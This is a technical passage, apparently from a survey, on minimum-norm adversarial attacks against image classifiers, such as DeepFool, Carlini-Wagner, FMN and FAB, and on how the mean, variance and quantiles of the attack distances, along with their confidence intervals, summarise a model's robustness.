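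When a classifier has more than two labels, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival label at every step and moves towards the nearest. For the L∞ norm, it divides the score gap by the L1 norm of the gradient difference and changes every pixel by that amount, up or down.

The method's main attraction is speed. It usually needed fewer than three steps to flip a label. On one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, while the search by Szegedy and colleagues took more than 50 seconds.

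### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner combined the two goals in a single sum. Their attack minimises

‖δ‖ₚ + c·g(x + δ),

where g measures how far the perturbed image is from getting a chosen target label, and the constant c sets how much that counts. They tried seven versions of g. The most effective was the highest score among the other labels minus the target label's score, with any negative result replaced by 0.

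The linear example shows how c weights the score gap against the size of the perturbation. The score gap is 1, and closing it takes an L2 perturbation of 0.2. With c = 0.1, the sum is 0.1 for the unchanged image and 0.2 at the boundary, so the best solution is no perturbation. With c = 0.5, the sum for the unchanged image rises to 0.5, so the boundary point is better. In this example, the boundary point is the best solution for any c above 0.2.

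On a real network, however, a large c makes the first steps of the search favor misclassification over small size, so the search can end at a larger perturbation than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search on each image to find the smallest c that works. The resulting perturbation size was within 5% of that from the best possible c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

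The attack also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which stays in that range for any w, and let the optimiser adjust w.

This search takes a lot of computation. The tests that compared versions of g used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target label. According to the paper, 1,000 steps per round would usually have been nearly as good. Finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label at all requires repeating the search for every other label and keeping the closest result.

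In these tests, the measured distance also depended on the objective. With randomly chosen target labels on MNIST, attacks with either objective always succeeded, but the mean L2 distance was 25% larger with cross-entropy (4.35) than with the score gap (3.47).

### Fast Minimum-Norm

Pintor, Roli and colleagues, in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, removed the constant c. Their attack, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), keeps the perturbation within a radius ε and changes the radius as the search proceeds. Let L be the correct label's lead over its closest rival, which is negative once the image is misclassified. Each iteration has three steps:

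1. Update the radius.
   - If no perturbation has flipped the label yet, set ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + L/‖∇L‖_q, the current size plus a linear estimate of the remaining distance.
   - If the current image is misclassified, multiply ε by (1 − γ), or use the smallest successful size so far if that is lower.
   - If the current image is classified correctly but an earlier one was not, multiply ε by (1 + γ).
2. Move the perturbation by a step of length α in the direction that lowers L fastest.
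3. Pull the perturbation back inside the radius and clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1.

In the curved example, the first radius is 0.706, the same as DeepFool's distance. If the label flips there and γ is 0.05, the radius shrinks to 0.670. If the next attempt fails, it grows to 0.704. The image moves back and forth across the boundary, and between crossings it can slide along the boundary towards a closer point. The swings get smaller during the run because both γ and α shrink.

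FMN builds on Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), an L2 attack that also adjusts a radius but always rescales the perturbation to match it. Pintor and colleagues argue that this rescaling hinders the search under other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels. FMN works with the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

### Fast Adaptive Boundary

Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) is closer to DeepFool. They argue that DeepFool strays too far because, after the first step, nothing in its update draws the search back to the original image. FAB approximates the boundary as flat near the current image x and then calculates two steps to it: δ from x and δ₀ from the original image x₀. The next image is a weighted average:

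x ← (1 − α)(x + ηδ) + α(x₀ + ηδ₀), clipped to valid pixel values.

The weight α is ‖δ‖/(‖δ‖ + ‖δ₀‖), capped at a fixed maximum. It is small when x is near the boundary, where the flat approximation is most accurate. The factor η is 1 or slightly more and helps the image cross the boundary.

Whenever the label flips, FAB records the distance, moves the image 10% of the way back to x₀, and continues from there. In the curved example with η = 1, the first iteration gives DeepFool's distance of 0.706. The move back puts the image at (0.44, 0.21), where the label is correct again, and the second iteration flips the label at a distance of 0.648. The minimum is 0.587, so the second iteration removes about half of the excess distance.

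A final search along the line between the original image and the best adversarial image shortens the distance further. FAB also accounts for the pixel limits when it calculates each step, whereas DeepFool ignores them and clips the result. Multiplying all the network's scores by a constant doesn't affect FAB, because it uses ratios of score gaps to gradients.

Pintor and colleagues compared these attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. The table gives their L2 results for a CIFAR-10 network that Madry and colleagues trained on attacked images. The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from an image that the network classifies differently from the original, then follows the decision boundary towards the original.

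| Attack | Median distance, settings tuned per image | Median distance, one setting for all | Milliseconds per forward pass | Forward passes to get within 10% of final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 0.61 | 0.67 | 24.9 | 28 |
| Brendel-Bethge | 0.63 | 0.86 | 26.6 | 22 |
| DDN | 0.64 | 0.66 | 24.1 | 13 |
| FAB | 0.66 | 0.77 | 84.3 | 18 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.67 | 0.86 | 25.9 | 67 |

The five attacks differ by only about 10% when tuned separately for each image. Most evaluators would use one setting for all images, and then the largest median is 30% above the smallest. Each pass of FAB is slow because it computes gradients for every label, so passes take longer as the number of labels grows.

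FMN's advantage was clearer under L1, where its median perturbation after tuning was 3.04 on the same network, compared with 3.75 for Brendel-Bethge and 4.79 for FAB. Under L∞, the three attacks performed almost equally. On two robust MNIST networks, Brendel-Bethge found slightly smaller L∞ perturbations than FMN, perhaps because noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hindered FMN's first steps.

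### APGD-min

Auto-PGD, the strongest part of AutoAttack in most tests, searches for any misclassification within a fixed budget. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published APGD-min, which gives Auto-PGD a moving radius like FMN's. It sets the first radius using the same kind of linear estimate. After a success, it shrinks the radius towards the smallest successful perturbation so far, and after a failure it increases the radius. These changes get smaller over the run.

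APGD-min uses Auto-PGD's gradient steps but scales their length with the radius, so shrinking the radius by 10% shortens the steps by 10%. At set checkpoints, it can halve the step size and restart from the best adversarial example. For L1, it follows the rules of an Auto-PGD version that changes only some pixels at each step.

### Searching over the budget

An evaluator can also get distances from an unmodified fixed-budget attack by running it on each image at several budgets. *AttackBench* does this with ten runs per image. Under L∞, it starts at one grey level, or 1/255, and doubles the budget after each failure or halves it after each success until it has one budget that fails and one that works. It then narrows the gap between them by repeatedly testing the midpoint.

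Suppose the classifier's label for an image changes at a perturbation of 2.6 grey levels. The runs at 1 and 2 levels fail, and the run at 4 succeeds, which leaves an interval from 2 to 4. Each of the seven remaining runs halves the interval, so the final one is 1/64 of a grey level wide.

This precision depends on the attack succeeding whenever a flip is possible. If it misses a possible flip at a budget of 3 levels, the search moves to larger budgets and never tests one that low again. The ten runs also share 2,000 queries, so each gets about 200. Even so, Cinà and colleagues found that Auto-PGD combined with this search often matched or beat attacks designed to minimise distance.

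### Stopping at the first label change

Siedel and colleagues used a cheaper method based on projected gradient descent (PGD), the simpler attack that Auto-PGD refines. Their algorithm takes small steps and stops as soon as the label is wrong:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Take one PGD step of a fixed size in a direction that raises the loss.
3. Classify the new image. If the label is wrong, stop and record the distance from the original.
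4. Otherwise, take the next step from the new image, up to a maximum of 500 steps.

They raised the maximum number of steps to 10,000 for the adversarially trained model because 500 steps were not enough to flip its labels. The table compares their step sizes with the mean distances on the standard model. Those distances combine results from this attack and a second one.

| Norm | Step size | Largest possible distance in 500 steps | Mean distance divided by step size |
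|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.0003 | 0.15 | 17 |
| L2 | 0.005 | 2.5 | 29 |
| L1 | 0.2 | 100 | 18 |

Smaller steps take longer but give smaller distances, since the step size limits the precision of the measurement. They don't correct a poor direction, though. The method follows the loss gradient and stops at the first flip, so, like DeepFool, it doesn't then search for a closer point on the boundary.

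Early-stopped PGD still compared well with slower attacks. In an L2 test on 20 images, the Carlini-Wagner attack took about 40 times as long on the standard model, even though Siedel and colleagues limited it to 40 iterations. Carlini-Wagner tended to find smaller perturbations, but early-stopped PGD did better on some images. Running both and keeping the smaller distance for each image therefore gives a better estimate than either alone, and takes little more time than running only Carlini-Wagner.

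The best companion attack depends on the norm. The one chosen for L∞ was HopSkipJump, which needs only the classifier's output. It did worse than early-stopped PGD on average but better on some images. The one chosen for L1 was an elastic-net attack, which combines L1 and L2 penalties and found smaller perturbations than PGD on almost every image.

Siedel and colleagues wrote their own stopping rule because the software they used, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), didn't provide a suitable one. ART's versions of PGD and AutoAttack kept going after the label changed and used the whole budget. If a label flips at 1.3 grey levels and the budget is 8, such an attack may return a perturbation of 8 levels. The attack correctly counts as a success at 8/255, but the measured distance is about six times too large.

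These versions still failed to stop at the label change when placed inside the early-stopping algorithm. ART has a robustness measure meant to stop attacks early, but it worked only with an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, and the resulting distances were too large to be competitive. The problem lies in the software rather than in PGD itself, and Siedel and colleagues acknowledge that another library may already offer a working version.

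### Which attacks lead

*AttackBench* ranks individual attacks by their optimality scores. Scionis and colleagues instead chose a combination of attacks for each norm. They repeatedly gave queries to whichever attack improved the combined result most per query, up to a total of 12,000 per image.

Three of the leading methods are new here. σ-zero is an L0 attack. PDGD and PDPGD are primal-dual methods, which adjust the relative weight of perturbation size and misclassification during the search instead of rerunning the search for each weight.

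| Norm | First in *AttackBench*, CIFAR-10 | First in *AttackBench*, ImageNet | Most queries in the 2026 combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | σ-zero | σ-zero (8,500) |
| L1 | PDPGD | Auto-PGD | APGD-min (9,000) |
| L2 | DDN | DDN | PDGD (6,100) |
| L∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD | Targeted Auto-PGD | APGD-min (7,500) |

σ-zero's lead under L0 is clear. On CIFAR-10 it scored 98.4%, and the next attack, FMN, scored 85.3%. Under L2, the top five scores on CIFAR-10 lie between 90.8% and 92.9%, with DDN and Auto-PGD level at the top, so the order means little.

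The last column doesn't rank individual attacks. DDN was available for the L2 combination but received no queries, perhaps because the other attacks already found perturbations as small as DDN's on most images.

A lower-ranked attack can also be a reasonable choice if it is faster. On CIFAR-10 under L∞, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6% in 626 seconds, while PDPGD scored 90.8% in 285 seconds. Under L1 on ImageNet, Auto-PGD beat PDPGD by less than one point and took three times as long.

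Cinà and colleagues looked for features that the best attacks share. Nearly all of them rescale the gradient so that its length doesn't determine the step size, and none of the attacks that ranked first uses a fixed step size. Early-stopped PGD uses one, which is a reason to treat it as a low-compute baseline rather than a replacement for these attacks.

### The same attack in different libraries

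Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found large differences between implementations of the same attack. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9%, while ART's version scored about 26%. By default, ART starts the attack from five random points instead of one, and the extra starts used up the query allowance before the search reached the smaller values of ε.

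An attack's original code can perform worse than another implementation. On ImageNet under L∞, the original Auto-PGD code scored 39.1%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. Under L2 the gap was slightly larger, at 36.2% against 95.9%. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used the difference of logits ratio, which is less affected by extreme confidence. The choice of implementation can matter more than the choice of attack, and an evaluator who reports only "Auto-PGD" leaves it out.

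Some versions of FAB and Carlini-Wagner compute the gradients of two scores separately. This takes two backward passes when one would be enough, so these versions get fewer iterations under a fixed query limit.

Other problems were bugs. One library's DeepFool failed on some valid labels, and one version of FMN crashed under L0. Many implementations also return the last perturbation they tried, even if an earlier one was smaller. *AttackBench* avoids this by monitoring every query and saving the smallest successful perturbation, but an evaluator who uses one of these implementations directly gets the larger distance.

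Siedel and colleagues took all their attacks from ART, so these differences also affect how to read their comparison. Early-stopped PGD clearly beat DeepFool in their tests, where DeepFool's distances were erratic and often large. ART's implementation may partly explain this, since its DeepFool scored only 32.3% in *AttackBench* under L2 on CIFAR-10. But the version in Foolbox, a library whose other attacks often rank near the top, scored only 40.6%, which suggests that DeepFool itself is also a weak way to measure distance.

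## What the mean, variance and quantiles of the distances show

An attack run on a test set produces one distance per input, and evaluators usually reduce that list to a mean, a median or a success rate. Each of these leaves out information, as a small example can show. Suppose ten inputs have minimum distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.8. Attack A returns a distance 10% above the minimum for every input. Attack B finds the exact minimum for nine inputs but returns 1.5 for the input whose minimum is 0.5.

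| Statistic | Minimum distances | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Variance | 0.51 | 0.617 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.85 | 0.935 | 0.95 |
| 90% quantile | 1.6 | 1.76 | 1.6 |
| Success rate at a budget of 1 | 70% | 60% | 60% |

The variance here is the sum of the squared differences from the mean, divided by ten. Evaluators who treat the inputs as a sample from a larger population divide by nine instead, which gives 0.567 for the minimum distances.

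The mean and the success rate are the same for both attacks. Within a budget of 1, each attack flips six of the seven inputs that can be flipped. A needs a perturbation of 1.1 for an input that can be flipped at 1.0, and B needs 1.5 for one that can be flipped at 0.5. The 90% quantile differs between the two attacks, but B's is the same as a perfect attack's because 0.5 and 1.5 are both below 1.6.

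B also looks better on variance, and its variance is even slightly below the true value. B's error moves an input's distance from 0.5 below the mean to 0.4 above the new mean, so a low variance doesn't establish that an attack is precise.

### The mean as an area under the robustness curve

The mean distance equals the area under the robustness curve. If R(ε) is the share of inputs whose distance is above ε, then

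mean distance = ∫ R(ε) dε, taken over all budgets from 0 upwards.

In the example, each input adds 0.1 to the height of the curve until the budget reaches its distance, so it contributes a horizontal strip 0.1 high and as wide as its distance. The total area of the ten strips is a tenth of the sum of the distances, which is the mean.

Dividing the same area into vertical rectangles gives the same answer. Robust accuracy is 100% up to a budget of 0.2, 90% from there to 0.4, and so on down to 10% between 1.6 and 2.8. The ten rectangles have areas of 0.20, 0.18, 0.08, 0.07, 0.12, 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.12, which add up to 1.0.

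The mean distance combines the success rates at all budgets with equal weight. An extra percentage point of robust accuracy between budgets of 2.0 and 2.1 raises the mean as much as one between 0.1 and 0.2. Someone who thinks that perturbations above 1 change what the image shows has no reason to give those budgets the same weight as smaller ones.

A similar formula holds for the variance. The square of a distance d is the integral of 2ε from 0 to d, so the mean squared distance is 2∫ ε R(ε) dε, and

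variance = 2∫ ε R(ε) dε − (∫ R(ε) dε)².

For the ten inputs, the variance is 1.51 − 1.00 = 0.51. The extra factor of ε gives large budgets more weight, so the stretch of the curve between 1.6 and 2.8 accounts for 12% of the area but 35% of the mean squared distance.

### How much a few hard inputs count

The input with a distance of 2.8 accounts for 28% of the mean and 64% of the variance. If a new version of the model raised that distance to 5.8, the mean would rise from 1.0 to 1.3 and the variance from 0.51 to 2.40. The median and the 90% quantile would not change.

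Changes to the easiest inputs affect the mean much less. Halving the five smallest distances lowers it by only 0.125. A model with both changes would have a mean of 1.175 and would look more robust than the original, even though half of its inputs would flip under perturbations half as large.

Means can also include perturbations that no attacker could make. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) studies a bird classifier that scores 312 readable concepts, such as beak shape, and then picks a species from those scores. Sridhar measured distances between sets of concept scores rather than between images, and added a training penalty that increases these distances. As the penalty's weight rose from 0 to 0.1, the reported perturbation size rose from 0.46 to about 4,250, and accuracy fell from 72.2% to 61.6%. At a weight of 0.3, the reported size was 49 million.

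Each concept score lies between 0 and 1, so two valid sets of 312 scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart in L2. Perturbation sizes in the thousands must come from the attack formula, which doesn't keep the scores in that range. These sizes suggest that the final layer's output has become very insensitive to changes in the scores, but they don't measure how much harder an attack has become.

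It's also unclear what kind of average these sizes are. Sridhar reports a second score, attackability, which is 1 divided by the distance. Up to rounding, each reported size is the reciprocal of the average attackability beside it. An ordinary mean would equal that reciprocal only if every input had the same distance.

If Sridhar averaged the reciprocals and then inverted the result, the numbers are harmonic means, which give more weight to small distances than ordinary means do. The harmonic mean of the ten distances in the example is 0.61. The input at 0.2 supplies 31% of the sum of reciprocals, and the input at 2.8 supplies only 2%. A harmonic mean could reach 4,250 only if nearly all the inputs had moved very far, whereas a few extreme inputs could produce an ordinary mean of that size. A median would help to settle the question. Sridhar lists the median and other quantiles of attackability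 among the metrics, but the results tables contain only averages.

### Averaging only the distances below a cap

One way to stop hard inputs from dominating is to leave them out of the average. Bastani and colleagues proposed a pair of statistics for a chosen budget ε. Adversarial frequency is the success rate at that budget, calculated from minimum distances. Adversarial severity is the mean distance of the inputs that flip within it:

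frequency = P(d ≤ ε), severity = E[d | d ≤ ε].

At a budget of 1, the example has a frequency of 70% and a severity of 4.4/7, or 0.629. Both numbers would be the same whether the hardest input's distance was 2.8 or 28.

The name causes some confusion because Bastani and colleagues describe a network as having high severity when the average distance is small, since a failure is severe if a tiny perturbation can cause it. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) keeps their wording and adds that a smaller value means a less robust model. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) uses the same term for the mean distance with no cap, so a reader who finds a severity of 0.6 in a paper has to check which definition it uses.

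Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important than severity, since a network with a low frequency resists perturbations within the budget most of the time. They use severity to distinguish networks with similar frequencies.

The example gives another reason to look at frequency first. Attack A's distances are larger than the minimum on every input, yet its severity at a budget of 1 is 0.623, slightly below the true 0.629. This is because A flips the input at 1.0 only at 1.1, which is over the budget, so that input no longer raises the average. For the same reason, a defence that increases the distance needed to flip every input can have a worse severity.

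Counting each distance above the cap as equal to the cap avoids this reversal. With a cap of 1, the mean is 0.74 for the true minima, 0.774 for attack A and 0.79 for attack B, so the perfect attack has the smallest value. This capped mean is the area under the robustness curve up to the cap.

Both methods still require choosing a cap. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues object to adversarial severity for that reason. They also object to the plain mean, because it can misrepresent individual inputs when the distances vary widely or include outliers.

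### Quantiles for attackers and defenders

A quantile needs no cap and doesn't depend on how far away the hardest inputs are. The 90% quantile is the smallest distance within which 90% of the inputs flip. In the example, it is 1.6. On the robustness curve, it is the budget at which robust accuracy drops to 10%.

The median is roughly the perturbation budget an attacker needs to flip half the inputs. A budget of 0.8 flips five of the ten, and the usual median of 0.85 is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth distances. The 90% quantile is nearly twice the median. Reporting both gives some idea of how much more perturbation the harder inputs require.

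Software often interpolates between neighbouring values for other quantiles too. A common default places the 90% quantile of ten values a tenth of the way from the ninth to the tenth, which gives 1.72 instead of 1.6. The two rules nearly always agree in a test on thousands of images, but the choice can matter a lot in a small test, especially if the attack never flips the hardest input, so its distance is infinite.

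Defenders usually care more about the smallest distances. A system that fails on one input in twenty may already be unacceptable, and the 90% quantile doesn't show how small a perturbation causes those first failures. Kielhöfer and colleagues propose the robustness margin, the largest perturbation budget at which the share of failures stays within a tolerated level σ. With σ = 0.05, it is the 5% quantile of the minimum distances. In their illustration, a network with a 5% quantile of 0.44 keeps the same label on 95% of inputs under any perturbation up to that size.

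Their main argument for the margin is that σ is easier to choose than ε. Engineers already set acceptable failure rates for many products, and setting them requires no knowledge of image norms or neural networks. That's an advantage, but once the calculation returns a margin of 0.44, somebody still has to decide whether perturbations of that size are large enough to cover the changes the system will encounter.

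The margin and the mean can rank networks differently. Kielhöfer and colleagues tested three MNIST networks from an earlier set of 12. One had the largest mean distance in that set, and another had the largest minimum distance. At σ = 0.05 these two were equally robust, and both were more robust than the third. The first network's high mean must come from inputs with larger distances, which a defender with a 5% tolerance would not count.

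Quantiles have an advantage over means when a paper uses a transformed score. Sridhar's attackability score is the reciprocal of distance, so its 95th percentile corresponds to the 5% quantile of the distances, and readers could convert it directly into a robustness margin. They can't recover the mean distance from the mean attackability.

Any single quantile can miss errors elsewhere in the list of distances. Attack B triples the distance of one input, but its 5% and 90% quantiles are still 0.2 and 1.6, the same as for a perfect attack. In this case the median shows the error, since it is 0.95 instead of 0.85.

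### Which statistics papers report

Papers on attacks mostly report a success rate and one average. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) reports the success rate, the mean distance of the successful attacks and the success rate within a distance cap, and also plots the whole curve. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) reports the success rate, the median distance and robustness curves. Pintor and colleagues also use medians, while Scionis and colleagues use the area under the curve.

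Measures of spread are less common. *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (Burkard and Lagesse, 2019) comes closest to reporting the mean, variance and 90% quantile together. It gives the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, but not the quantile.

| Paper | Average | Spread or tail | Attacks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Mean | Success rate within a cap, plot of the whole curve | Left out of the mean |
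| Burkard and Lagesse | Mean | Standard deviation, minimum, maximum | None occurred |
| Rony and colleagues | Median | Robustness curves | Median undefined if most fail |
| Siedel and colleagues | Mean | Plot of all distances | Largest distance found |
| Kielhöfer and colleagues | None | 5% quantile with an interval | Not applicable: distances come from proofs |

Burkard and Lagesse wanted to know whether ordinary design choices make a network for MNIST harder to attack. They picked one typical image of each digit and used the Carlini-Wagner attack to turn it into each of the other digits. Their statistics therefore describe the spread across pairs of digits, not across a test set. Three of the networks had these L2 distances:

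| Network | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.28 | 0.93 | 1.21 | 3.84 |
| Half the input pixels dropped at random in training | 2.63 | 1.02 | 1.60 | 4.02 |
| Filters that move two pixels at a time | 1.60 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 2.79 |

The standard deviation is about 40% of the mean in all three networks, so the last network's distances are no more consistent in relative terms than the first's, even though their standard deviation is much smaller. The distances have mostly shrunk or grown together, much as attack A scales every distance by 1.1. Checking for this requires both the mean and the standard deviation.

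They also trained 100 copies of the standard network to see how much the statistics vary between training runs. The standard deviation was 0.03 for the mean, 0.10 for the minimum and 0.09 for the maximum. A minimum or maximum depends on a single pair of digits, so a difference of 0.1 between two networks could easily be noise.

Two papers can report very different mean distances for nearly the same attack if they round pixel values differently. Zhang and colleagues round every attacked image to ordinary pixel values, because an attacker who publishes an image has to store it that way. With 20 steps on ImageNet, their attack had a mean L2 distance of 1.44 when they rounded only at the end, 0.41 when they rounded at every step, and 0.35 when they also adjusted the steps to allow for the rounding. The success rate was 100% in all three cases.

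### How many inputs a quantile needs

A test set is a sample, so its quantiles differ somewhat from the population's. An evaluator can compute a confidence interval for a quantile without assuming anything about the distribution's shape.

Suppose the test uses 100 inputs drawn at random, and let q be the true 90% quantile of the distances. Each distance has a 90% chance of being below q, so the number below q follows a binomial distribution. If that number is from 84 to 95, q lies between the 84th and 96th smallest distances. This happens with probability 95.6%, so the interval between those two distances covers q with about 95.6% confidence.

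Kielhöfer and colleagues use the same idea, with these two positions in the sorted list:

lower = B⁻¹(α/2) + 1, upper = B⁻¹(1 − α/2) + 1.

B⁻¹ is the quantile function of the binomial distribution, and α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. For the 90% quantile of 100 inputs, the formula gives an interval with the 85th and 96th smallest distances as its endpoints. This interval covers the true value only 93.6% of the time, although the stated confidence level is at least 95%. Leaving out the "+ 1" in the lower position raises the coverage to at least 95%.

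The error is small with 100 inputs, but no choice of positions works when the sample is too small. With ten inputs, there is a 35% chance that even the largest distance lies below the true 90% quantile. An evaluator needs at least 36 inputs for the largest distance to exceed the true 90% quantile with a probability of 97.5%, and at least 72 for the smallest distance to lie below the true 5% quantile with the same probability.

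This explains why, in experiments by Kielhöfer and colleagues with fewer than 20 inputs, their intervals often indicated that one of two equally robust networks was more robust. For ten inputs and σ = 0.05, their formula gives the interval from the smallest distance to the third smallest. This interval contains the true 5% quantile only 39% of the time, because in most samples of ten every distance is above that quantile.

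The interval narrows slowly as the number of inputs grows. With 1,000 inputs, the interval for the 90% quantile runs from about the 881st to the 919th smallest distance. As a share of the inputs, that's roughly a third as wide as the interval for 100 inputs.

The usual interval for a mean is that mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of inputs. If 100 inputs had the same mean and variance as the ten in the example, the standard error would be 0.071 and the interval would run from 0.86 to 1.14. A long tail makes the interval less reliable because a sample may contain too few of the hard inputs.

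These intervals are too wide for comparing two attacks on the same inputs. Attack A's interval would run from about 0.95 to 1.25 and overlap the interval for the true minima, even though A is worse on every input. The evaluator should first subtract the distances input by input. A's excess distances have a mean of 0.1 and a standard error of only 0.007, so A is clearly worse. Pairing probably also helps when comparing models, since Bosman and colleagues found that distances on different networks are generally positively correlated across inputs, though less strongly for test images than for training images.

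None of these intervals accounts for weaknesses in the attack. If an attack overestimates every minimum distance by 10%, testing more inputs will only give a more precise estimate of a distance that is 10% too large.

### A shortcut for log-normal distances

An evaluator who knows the shape of the distribution can get a narrower interval from the same inputs. Kielhöfer and colleagues propose a method for distances that follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a normal bell curve. Such a distribution has no negative values and a long upper tail, which is roughly how lists of distances look. The method works as follows:

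1. Take the natural logarithm of every distance.
2. Calculate the mean m and the standard deviation s of the logarithms.
3. Estimate the quantile as exp(m + z·s), where z is 1.28 for the 90% quantile and −1.64 for the 5% quantile.
4. Calculate the ends of the interval with the noncentral t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in both m and s.

For the ten minimum distances, m is −0.238 and s is 0.744. The estimated 90% quantile is 2.05, compared with 1.6 from counting, and the estimated 5% quantile is 0.23. With only ten inputs, the method can also put an upper limit on the 90% quantile, which counting cannot do, but at 95% confidence that limit is about 4.5, which is too high to be much use.

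The formulas printed in *Robustness Margin* leave out the logarithms in step 2, although the surrounding text specifies logged values. Anyone who copied the formulas into code would use the mean and standard deviation of the raw distances and estimate the 90% quantile as exp(1 + 1.28 × 0.714), or 6.8, which is more than twice the largest distance in the list.

Kielhöfer and colleagues compared the two methods using 1,000 images for each of the three MNIST networks. They computed the distances with a verifier, a program that proves that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label. They then drew random samples of 10 to 850 distances, 1,000 times for each sample size, and recorded how often the intervals for two networks did not overlap.

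The log-normal method needed about 100 inputs to identify the more robust network reliably, while the counting method needed at least 200. Computing a single distance can take hours, so halving the number of inputs saves a lot of time. When the intervals were wrong, they usually overlapped even though one network was more robust, and they seldom showed the less robust network as better.

The experiment used the counting method's own result from 850 draws as the reference value, so it shows that the two methods agree on these data, but not that either gives the right answer for new images. It also covers only three networks, all for MNIST.

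Kielhöfer and colleagues recommend adding inputs and recalculating until the intervals separate. This saves computation, but a 95% interval has its stated confidence only when the number of inputs is fixed in advance. Repeated checking makes it more likely that the intervals of two equally robust networks will separate by chance, so the evaluator should either set the sample size beforehand or use a stricter confidence level.

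### Where the log-normal assumption fails

The shortcut depends on earlier work by Bosman and colleagues, who measured distances under L∞ for 12 MNIST networks with ordinary training. For 11 of the 12, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution. They contrast this with a 2023 study by J. Liu and colleagues, who reported that some networks' distances seemed to follow a normal distribution.

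The test was the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. Bosman and colleagues used up to 100 training images and 100 test images per network. With 100 inputs, the standard version of the test rejects a distribution at the 5% level only if the gap reaches about 14 percentage points. Passing it is therefore fairly weak evidence that a distribution fits, particularly towards the tails, where the gaps tend to be small and where the 5% and 90% quantiles lie.

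Bosman and colleagues found that most distributions for networks with adversarial training were not log-normal. The same was generally true of their convolutional networks, the usual type for images, with or without adversarial training. Part of the mismatch may come from the measurements, because the verifier often ran out of time on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign images, and the researchers don't consider those distributions reliable.

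Even so, the evidence for the assumption comes mainly from small, ordinary networks on MNIST, and evaluators mostly want to compare robust networks on harder images. The counting interval is safer for those comparisons. It needs about twice as many inputs, but an attack can process them much faster than a verifier can.

### Inputs that the attack never flips

So far every input has had a finite distance. Suppose now that an attack finds the exact minimum for the first nine inputs in the example but never flips the one at 2.8. The evaluator can treat the failure in several ways:

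| Treatment of the failed input | Mean | Variance | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (attack succeeds at 2.8) | 1.0 | 0.51 | 1.6 |
| Drop it | 0.80 | 0.167 | 1.6 |
| Use the largest distance found, 1.6 | 0.88 | 0.208 | 1.6 |
| Count it as infinite | Infinite | Undefined | 1.6 |

Dropping the input where the attack failed makes the attack look 20% better than a perfect one and cuts the variance by two thirds. Substituting the largest distance found reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. If the evaluator is measuring the model instead of the attack, the error makes the model look less robust, because a model that isn't flipped on its hardest input gets a lower mean distance than one that is.

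Zhang and colleagues average over successful attacks only, because "distortion makes no sense for a failure". Their results show how misleading this average can be without the success rate. The table compares short and long runs of DDN on an adversarially trained MNIST network, and two settings of the Carlini-Wagner attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The cap is an L2 distance of 2 for MNIST and 0.7 for CIFAR-10.

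| Attack | Success rate | Mean of successes | Success rate within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, 20 steps | 29% | 1.68 | 20% |
| DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 2.38 | 32% |
| Carlini-Wagner, one run of 100 steps | 87% | 0.38 | 76% |
| Carlini-Wagner, five runs of 20 steps | 99% | 0.56 | 81% |

In both pairs, the attack that fails more often has a mean about 30% lower, because it flips mainly the easy inputs. Ranking the attacks by success rate within the cap reverses the order in each pair. An attack that fails more often doesn't always have a lower mean. When a version of PGD was run on ImageNet for 100 steps instead of 20, its success rate rose from 63% to 100% and its mean fell from 3.63 to 1.85. Longer runs flip harder inputs, which raises the mean, but they also find smaller perturbations on the easy ones, which lowers it, and either effect can be larger.

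The median handles failed attacks better than the mean does, as long as the calculation includes them. Rony and colleagues read the median from the robustness curve and leave it undefined if an attack fails on most inputs, because accuracy then never falls to 50%. On one robust MNIST network, for example, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on only 3% of the images.

A blank entry is less misleading than a mean over that 3%, but they summarise four MNIST networks with a geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of the four values), so one undefined median unnecessarily leaves the whole entry blank. The geometric mean also changes what their success rates mean. They report about 40% for Carlini-Wagner, but if the attack succeeds on nearly every image for the other three networks, the ordinary average is about 76%.

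An attack can fail on some images and still have a defined median. In Rony and colleagues' L1 tests on ImageNet, the longer run of FMN had a median of 7.58 and a success rate of about 94%. Their own attack, ALMA, had a median of 12.10 and never failed. FMN is clearly better on a typical image, but ALMA is better on the hardest ones. Adding the 90% quantile would show whether FMN's lead lasts for most of the images or disappears soon after the median.

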